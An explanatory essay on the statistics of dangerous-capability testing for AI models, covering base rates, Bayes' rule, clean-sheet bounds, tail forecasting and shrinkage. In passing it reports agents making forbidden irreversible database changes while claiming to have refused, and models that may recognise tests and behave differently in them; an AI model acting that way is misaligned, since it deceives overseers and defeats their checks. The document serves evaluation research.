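# Base Rates or Tail Sensitivity in Predicting Dangerous AI Capabilities

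## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers and some government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. The tests are often inconclusive because many are small or measure something only loosely related to the harm. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Some would adjust a surprising estimate to bring it closer to what past cases suggest. Others would give explicit attention to the unlikely but severe possibility, since an average can obscure it.

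In 2026 SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any earlier model on three of four tests of biological knowledge. In a simplified version of such a case, a developer's new model does surprisingly well on a cheap set of virology questions. No earlier model had the capability that worries the staff, and a thorough test would take months. The developer must decide before launch whether to add safeguards, which cost money and will turn away some honest biologists. One staff member points out that cheap tests often misfire and that no model has ever had this capability. Another answers that the same was true of every capability before the first model had it.

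### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Question sets are the quickest tests to run. A program puts a fixed list of questions to the model and marks the answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says this takes days. One of the harder sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about 61% on this test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

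In an agent task, a model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps on its own. For example, SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from their scientific papers. Another task was to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch hazardous orders, and a version without safeguards scored 69.8% on it.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model by hand and judge how far its answers would help an attacker. They can probe more deeply than a question set can, but the result depends on the judgment of very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

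Uplift trials come closest to the real question. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, so researchers compare a group given the model with a group given only the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these trials with automated tests, which are broad and easy to repeat but miss the back-and-forth of actual misuse. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had non-experts draft attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Expert-quality instructions appeared across the domains, but the researchers could confirm material uplift only in the radiological one. Judging by instruction quality alone would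 have raised several alarms that the full comparison did not support.

A weak evaluation is a test whose result is only somewhat more likely if the capability is present than if it is absent. Question sets tend to be weak, partly because a model can do well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. Two trials from February 2026 show how wide that gap can be. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems done at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core sequence of tasks, compared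 with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reasonably warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. But a developer with only a question-set score has to guess how much the model would help in a laboratory, and these trials suggest that the guess can be badly wrong.

Even the laboratory trial is now out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed its transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials for the cloning task, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments. The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. So by the time the most expensive kind of test had produced a careful answer, better models had replaced the ones it tested.

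Question sets can also understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's capabilities, and under-elicitation is when that effort falls short. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by contrast, take low scores on biology benchmarks as a good sign and call high scores "highly ambiguous".

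### Three things called rare

People on both sides of the dispute describe dangerous capabilities as rare, and they do not always mean the same thing.

A capability can be *rare among models*, meaning that few models have it. The base rate is how often something has been true in a chosen set of comparable past cases, which here are earlier models. It depends heavily on which capability is meant. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It assessed Mythos 5.1 for a harder capability, replacing the specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs to make a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model could not do this, and *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed that it probably could not.

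A capability can be *rare among attempts*. A model may give usable help once in a thousand tries, and a patient user can try that many times. The base rate here is the share of one model's attempts that succeed. Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate also depends on the testers' methods, since changing the prompts or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

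Finally, harm can be *rare in consequence*, because a capability seldom leads all the way to an attack. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate. AI can supply some missing rungs, such as information or troubleshooting, but not a laboratory or fissile material. The same model may therefore lift a trained team through the gate and leave a novice far below it. There is little evidence about how often anyone starts working toward an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These are only the cases that Anthropic found and published, so they don't establish how often such use occurs.

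Much of the disagreement comes from applying a base rate of one kind to a question of another. For example, the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks is mainly evidence about consequences. It is weak evidence that a new model lacks the capability to assist one, because models could have that capability for years while would-be attackers lack materials, skill or nerve. A tester who sees a model fail 99 times in 100 and concludes that it is incapable makes a similar mistake, using a success rate per attempt to answer whether the model can do the task at all.

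Alarmed readers make the opposite mistake when they treat an 11% chance that a model has a capability as an 11% chance of catastrophe. If a model with the capability had a one in 1,000 chance per year of leading to a successful attack (an invented figure), the yearly chance of a successful attack through this model would be about one in 9,000, which may or may not be tolerable.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

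Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change a belief. Its handiest version uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior is the probability before the new evidence and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. Then:

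posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of models like the developer's, the one with the surprising virology score, have the capability, and that the test comes out positive for 60% of capable models and 10% of the others. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 60% divided by 10%, which is 6. The posterior odds are therefore 6 to 49, which is a probability of about 11% that the model has the capability.

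A clean result works the same way. Capable models come out clean 40% of the time and the others 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.44 and the probability falls from 2% to about 0.9%. Counting a thousand imaginary models gives the same answers without any algebra:

| | Positive test | Clean test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not capable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All models | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

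Of the 110 models with a positive test, 12 have the capability. Of the 890 with a clean test, 8 have it.

The 60% is the test's hit rate, the share of capable models that test positive. The developer wants the share of positive models that are capable, so a positive result does not make the capability 60% likely. Kaur points out that the evidence comes from the gap between the positive rates for capable models and for the rest, so a high hit rate alone does not make a test good. If a test were positive for 90% of capable models and 85% of the rest, a positive result would raise the developer's estimate from 2% to only 2.1%.

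More testing helps if the tests are independent. A second positive result from a test with the same rates would multiply the odds by 6 again and bring the probability to about 42%. Positive results on two virology question sets that share a flaw would not raise it that far, because a flaw that caused a false positive on the first set would probably cause one on the second.

In practice, developers seldom know the two rates. To measure the rate for models with the capability, they need a reference model that certainly has it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The rate for models without the capability is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that they lack it.

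### The two positions

The case for base rates begins with the 98 false positives in the table. When a capability is uncommon among models, even a fairly good test flags mostly models that lack it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a positive result is right half the time only if the likelihood ratio reaches 99. At a base rate of 2%, the ratio must reach 49, and the developer's test has a ratio of 6. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues more generally that a small enough base rate can overwhelm any fixed likelihood ratio.

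The staff noticed this model because it scored unusually well, and unusually good scores owe something to luck. A defender of base rates still counts the test as evidence. The rise from 2% to 11% is more than fivefold and may well justify paying for a better test. But the defender objects to treating a striking score as nearly conclusive, because most such scores come from models without the capability.

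Those who favour tail-sensitive estimates, which give weight to unlikely extreme values as well as to the average or most likely one, begin by asking where the 2% prior came from. It is a judgment drawn from weaker models, not a frequency measured in a large sample of models as strong as the new one. Had the prior been 10%, the same positive test would have given a 40% probability that the model has the capability. The base-rate side can fairly reply that the error might run the other way, and that a prior of 0.5% would have given 3%. Those who favour tail-sensitive estimates answer that these two errors would not do equal damage.

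Uplift also comes in degrees, and a single best estimate conceals how large it might be. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This could be read as a modest benefit that might be zero. A reader concerned with the tail, the part of the distribution that holds extreme and unlikely values, would ask for the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the true value lies above a stated threshold. For a threshold of 2.62, it is about one in forty under their statistical model. Under-elicitation adds to the worry, because a more skilled user might have got more out of the AI models than the participants did.

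Two large developers have put the tail-sensitive view into practice, adding protections without claiming that their models probably had the dangerous capability. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging in *ChatGPT agent* that it did "not have definitive evidence" of the capability.

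An estimate concerns what one should believe, which is a separate question from the decision about what to do. Ho and Berg made this distinction in reviewing the biological tests behind Anthropic's move. They judged that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still thought the precaution largely justified. Similarly, two people can accept the 11% and disagree about safeguards, because the choice also depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

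Mixing the estimate with the decision makes both worse. Suppose the tester rounds 11% up to 30% to be safe, and a manager who doesn't know this adds her own safety margin. The company has then counted its caution twice, and the people deciding can't tell what probability the evidence supported. A tester who wants the launch to go ahead can also distort the decision by rounding down. Some developers guard against this pressure by having different people assess a model and decide about its release. The Frontier Model Forum describes this practice as giving technical experts some distance from the demands of the project.

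## What small tests can show about rare behaviour

In the virology example, the developer had to guess how often the test comes out positive for models with and without the capability. Estimating how often a single model does something takes less guesswork. Testers can count attempts and hits (attempts in which the behaviour appears) and work out how far the count should change their minds.

### What a clean sheet rules out

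Many safety tests end with no hits, a result that testers call a clean sheet. Suppose that a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no hit in one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of no hits in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean sheet leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

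p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who gets no hits in 300 attempts can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the method, which would lead a tester to make this statement wrongly at most about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1% or more. The probability that a particular model's rate is below 1% also depends on the prior.

Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers, an exact calculation puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result is good evidence against a rate of 1%, which would produce it only 0.5% of the time, but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would produce it 59% of the time. A model with the lower rate could therefore pass the test and then give about 1,000 harmful answers for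 every million such requests. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the 59% below 5%, and about 30,000 to do the same for a rate of one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

To revise a probability with Bayes' rule, a tester needs a likelihood ratio, and therefore two rates to compare: a worrying one, p1, and an acceptable one, p0. A model with rate p1 produces a clean sheet with probability (1 − p1)^n, and a model with rate p0 does so with probability (1 − p0)^n. Dividing one by the other gives

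likelihood ratio of a clean sheet = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A tester who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%. If the alternative were a model that never shows the behaviour, p0 would be zero and the ratio 0.59, which is still weak evidence. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio drops to 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%. In Kaur's analysis, how small the ratio must be before a developer relies on it depends on the consequences of the two possible errors.

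### When one hit outweighs a clean sheet

Exactly one hit in n attempts has a likelihood ratio of

(p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − 1)

At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, p1/p0 is 2 and the remaining factor is about 0.77, so the ratio is 1.54. A single hit therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while no hits would divide them by 1.30, so the hit is stronger evidence. For more common behaviour, finding no hits is stronger evidence. The table shows Kaur's results for 520 prompts as changes in the odds, with each row comparing a rate with half that rate.

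| Worse rate | Clean sheet | Exactly one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divides its odds by 13.7 | divides its odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divides by 1.30 | multiplies by 1.54 |
| 0.01% | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | divides by 1.003 | multiplies by 1.99 |

If a model misbehaved at a rate of 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five hits, while a rate of 0.5% would produce between two and three. A single hit therefore counts in the model's favour because it fits the lower rate better, and no hits would fit it better still. When the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower is half that, one hit supports the higher rate as strongly as no hits supports the lower. With 100,000 prompts, this happens at a rate of about 0.0007%, so finding no hits in a larger test is informative about rarer behaviour.

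If a test of 520 prompts finds no instances of a behaviour, that barely changes the probability that the behaviour occurs at a rate of one in 10,000. A tester who gave that rate a 2% probability before the test would still give it more than 1.9% afterwards. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, and the test does not help settle the argument over where the prior came from.

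Hits count for much more when the question is whether the model can do the task at all, since one genuine success shows that it can. But if an automatic grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, there is a 41% chance of at least one false hit in 520 prompts. Kaur therefore applies this argument only to hits that testers can reproduce, and makes their weight depend on how often the procedure produces false hits.

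### Discrimination and positive controls

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to strengthen a clean result. The same formula applies to expert red-teaming if p1 and p0 are the chances that the whole procedure finds the behaviour in a worrying model and in an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts would succeed against a worrying model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or 0.11. A fixed question set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio if it had to distinguish a 0.1% rate of the behaviour from a 0.05% rate.

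Now suppose the team would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time. Even if it failed in five separate campaigns, the ratio would fall only to 0.13. So the share of successful attacks, which red-teamers often report, is not enough to judge a clean result.

The 90% has to come from running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability, which is called a positive control. Suppose two laboratories each report a clean result, neither procedure ever produces a false alarm, and the prior is 2%. If one laboratory's testers find the capability in their control nine times in ten, their clean result lowers the probability to 0.2%. If the other's find it one time in ten, the probability falls only to 1.8%. A reader who sees only the clean results cannot tell which is stronger evidence. Even a control can overstate the detection rate if the capability is easier to elicit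 from the reference model than from the new one, for instance because the new model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### What counts as one attempt

All these calculations assume independent attempts, and many question sets violate the assumption. Their writers often produce dozens of prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

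design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 shows that the test is equivalent to one with about 153 independent prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats the division as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

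Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's published test of Claude 2, a 2023 model, used 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for a release, because users receive responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

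Repeated runs are essential when testing AI agents. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine models carry out 20 office tasks in simulated company databases. A program compared each database before and after a run to check for irreversible changes outside the agent's instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 caused such damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. That task required a board's approval before the model acted. At that rate, a single run would miss the damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the development set, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage, and a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. In a smaller group of models held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but from only five pairs. Khurdi also found that one family of models made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused,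 so a grader who read only their replies would have recorded those runs as clean.

When a task has several steps, the meaning of zero successes depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a 2024 test that split a long task into four milestones. Testers started each of two Gemini models ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and both models failed every time. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures per model are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone, because 0.912^40 is about 0.025.

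If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and at 8.8% each the chance of that is about one in 17,000. A test with no successes then supports a risk of completing the task below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in any order, and the same test result supports that risk level for only 10 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also had to assume that an agent in real use does no better at each milestone than it did from the prepared positions, which the test did not check. If a developer reports no successes without saying whether agents can save their work, the number of attempts the result covers is uncertain by a factor of at least 17.

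### Concluding that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns these ideas into a formal test. Testers choose a threshold success rate in advance. They may declare the capability absent only if a model with that success rate would rarely have produced as few successes as they observed. "Absent" therefore means that the model succeeds less often than the threshold, which should reflect how many attempts a determined user could make.

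Testers can save effort by checking the evidence as they go. In a sequential test, they update a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stop once it crosses an upper or lower limit set beforehand. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. That would cut 3,000 attempts to 1,800 at best, but a behaviour ten times rarer would still need about ten times as many.

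Testing many capabilities further increases the number of attempts needed. If ten capabilities were all exactly at the threshold, and testers accepted a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. When no attempt succeeds, this turns the rule of three into a rule of 5.3, so each capability needs over three-quarters more attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims based on them.

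### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Question sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas a popular model answers billions. A count of zero failures also doesn't distinguish a query the model nearly failed from one it firmly refused. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use that difference to forecast behaviour that never appeared in the test.

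Their method starts from the fact that a language model's answers vary from run to run. The elicitation probability of a query is the share of answers to it that show the behaviour. A query at one in 10,000 is more worrying than a query at one in a billion, although both would almost certainly look clean in a single run. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

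A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. The reason for this transformation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

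ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit this line to them by least squares. Among n queries in real use, the worst one should lie roughly where the share above it is 1/n. Putting 1/n into the equation and solving for the score gives

forecast score = −(ln n + b)/a

Reversing the transformation, with p = exp(−exp(−score)), gives the forecast elicitation probability of the worst query.

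Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. This tenfold step in rarity shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that each further tenfold step shrinks it by another third, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60, which is far higher than any in the test.

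The same line can be used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all n queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, because many small risks add up.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and the two base models they came from, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries per substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses that curve to estimate the extremes.

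| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The comparison supports those who favour tail-sensitive estimates on one point, because a curve fitted to typical queries usually made the worst ones look safer than they were. The gap between the two methods was wider for forecasts of how often a query would pass a fixed danger level, with average errors of about 0.8 powers of ten for the line and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the baseline.

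The line still made large errors. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were also too high about twice as often as they were too low. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous, but they treat a tendency to err in either direction as a bias to remove, which keeps the estimate separate from any decision based on it.

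Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, but neither method measures uplift.

### Measuring the tail more cheaply

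Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a few are not enough. The study put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Some of that 74% may be due to errors by the automatic grader, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can err. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false positive for 63% of requests at that sample size. More sampling also changed which models looked safest. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them after 1,000 samples each.

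Their remedy is importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the copy, it counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate, and it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate such probabilities, and its results could also be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

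*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential simulation that an outsider can use. It breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. The researchers send random artificial prompts, keep the tenth that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on those prompts, and repeat. They tested the method on runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they narrowed to the top tenth three times, after which about a third of the responses were that long. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 by a third gives an estimate of roughly one in 3,000. The test used 3,700 responses, and direct sampling of that many would have produced about one runaway answer.

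The simulation needs a graded measure of severity to identify which responses are nearer to the event. Response length is one such measure, but many dangerous tasks may lack one if an attempt one step short of success looks much like an ordinary failure. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

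In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) change the model instead of the measurement. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, forecast the worst cases in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model must keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a simulated maze with traps.

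A model could make such forecasts come true by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only training signals that lower a risk score. They also checked whether the trained models had merely learned to leak the password later in an answer, where the score would not register it, and found no leaks in 8,064 longer answers per model. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

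### When real use differs from the test

All these forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. For ordinary traffic, developers can match that distribution fairly closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes the openings of real conversations and has a new model continue them. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted the rate after release better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Imperfect replay caused more of the error than changes in what users asked. But Eshra and colleagues point out that the approach loses precision when the behaviour is very rare, because the behaviour still has to appear in the test for it to be counted.

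Deliberate misuse is harder to sample. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary users, which their designers would expect. Nobody can yet check how well they represent attackers, because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Attackers also change their approach when it fails, but Jones and colleagues assume they don't.

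Small changes in prompts can greatly change the results. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several powers of ten. Eshra and colleagues found that switching to a different source of artificial prompts could change their estimate for the same model a hundredfold. They present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

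Even if test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, the test may miss the worst kind of query. If 1,000 test queries include none of some unusual kind, then by the rule of three, that kind could still make up as much as 0.3% of use, or 270 of the next 90,000 queries. A line through the ten highest test scores contains no information about those queries. Schwarzer and Niekum found this sort of failure with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, compared with 34% of cases in the original experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance in the same way, while real users ask in many different ways.

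Forecasts are also less certain the further they extend beyond the test. Those in the original experiments covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They suggest that developers keep updating the forecast with queries from actual use, which would reveal new kinds of request and shorten the extrapolation. However, developers must choose their launch safeguards before they have those queries.

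## Why pulling estimates toward a base rate reduces error

A developer choosing safeguards before launch often has one noisy test of the new model and a longer record of earlier models. Shrinkage combines the two by moving the test result toward a base rate or group average, and it moves the result further when the test is noisier. On average, the adjusted estimates are closer to the truth than the raw ones. But shrinkage can produce large errors for unusual models, which are the ones safety staff most want to find.

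### The shrinkage formula

If the prior and the test's errors both follow normal curves, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

estimate = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (observation − prior mean)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the new evidence, which is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

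Suppose earlier models averaged 20 on a virology test, with a standard deviation of 5, and a new model scores 45. The standard error is 10, meaning that if the same model took many versions of the test, its scores would typically vary by about 10 points. The prior variance is 25 and the error variance is 100, so the weight is 25/125, or 0.2. The new score is 25 points above the average, and the estimate rises by a fifth of that:

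20 + 0.2 × 25 = 25

The most probable explanation for a score of 45 is a true ability of 25 combined with luck of two standard errors. A true ability of 45 would be five standard deviations above the average, whereas a model of average ability could reach that score with luck of 2.5 standard errors, which is far more common.

The estimate of 25 still has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so under the same assumptions there is a 13% chance that the model's true ability is above 30. If a policy required safeguards at 30, a manager could accept the estimate and still want the safeguards.

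A more precise test would get more weight. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error to 5, and the same score would give an estimate of 32.5. The prior's standard deviation matters just as much, and it has to describe the spread of true abilities, not of raw scores, which vary more because each one contains noise. Raw scores on this test would have a standard deviation of about 11, and a tester who used that as the prior's standard deviation would get an estimate of 34 instead of 25.

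Nobody knows the prior variance exactly, so it helps to check how much the estimates depend on it. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, recommend reporting estimates at several pooling strengths. A strength of 1 gives the formula above, and a strength of 0 leaves out the earlier models.

| Pooling strength | Weight on the new score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 |
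| 0.25 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 21.5 |

Shrinkage reduces error by accepting some bias to reduce noise. A weight of 0.2 cuts the noise variance from 100 to 4, but it also moves the average estimate four-fifths of the way from the model's true ability to 20. The overall effect is less error for ordinary models and more for exceptional ones. The typical error in the next table is the square root of the expected squared error.

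| True ability | Typical error of the raw score | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 45 | 10 | 20.1 |

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives the general condition. Shrinkage reduces error if the squared distance between the truth and the prior mean is less than the error variance plus twice the prior variance. Here that limit is 150, so the distance must be less than about 12 points. Across all the models the prior describes, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 10 to 4.5. For a model whose true ability is 45, it doubles the error, and the estimate is almost always too low.

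### Stein's result and 18 baseball players

Someone who distrusts the prior can object that the formula only moves the argument to the choice of prior mean and variance. A theorem from the 1950s answers part of this objection. Charles Stein proved that when a statistician estimates three or more quantities from noisy measurements, the raw measurements are not the best estimates. In 1961 Stein and Willard James published a simple rule that does better. For k quantities, each measured with a noise variance of 1, it is

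estimate = guess + [1 − (k − 2)/S] × (observation − guess)

Here S is the sum of the squared distances between the observations and the guesses. If noise were the only source of these differences, S would be about k. When S is close to k, most of the differences are probably noise, and the estimates move nearly all the way to the guesses. When S is ten times k, they hardly move. In effect, the rule uses the data to estimate the weight that the shrinkage formula takes from the prior. Its total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements whatever the true values are. This holds even if the guesses are poor, though the improvement is then small.

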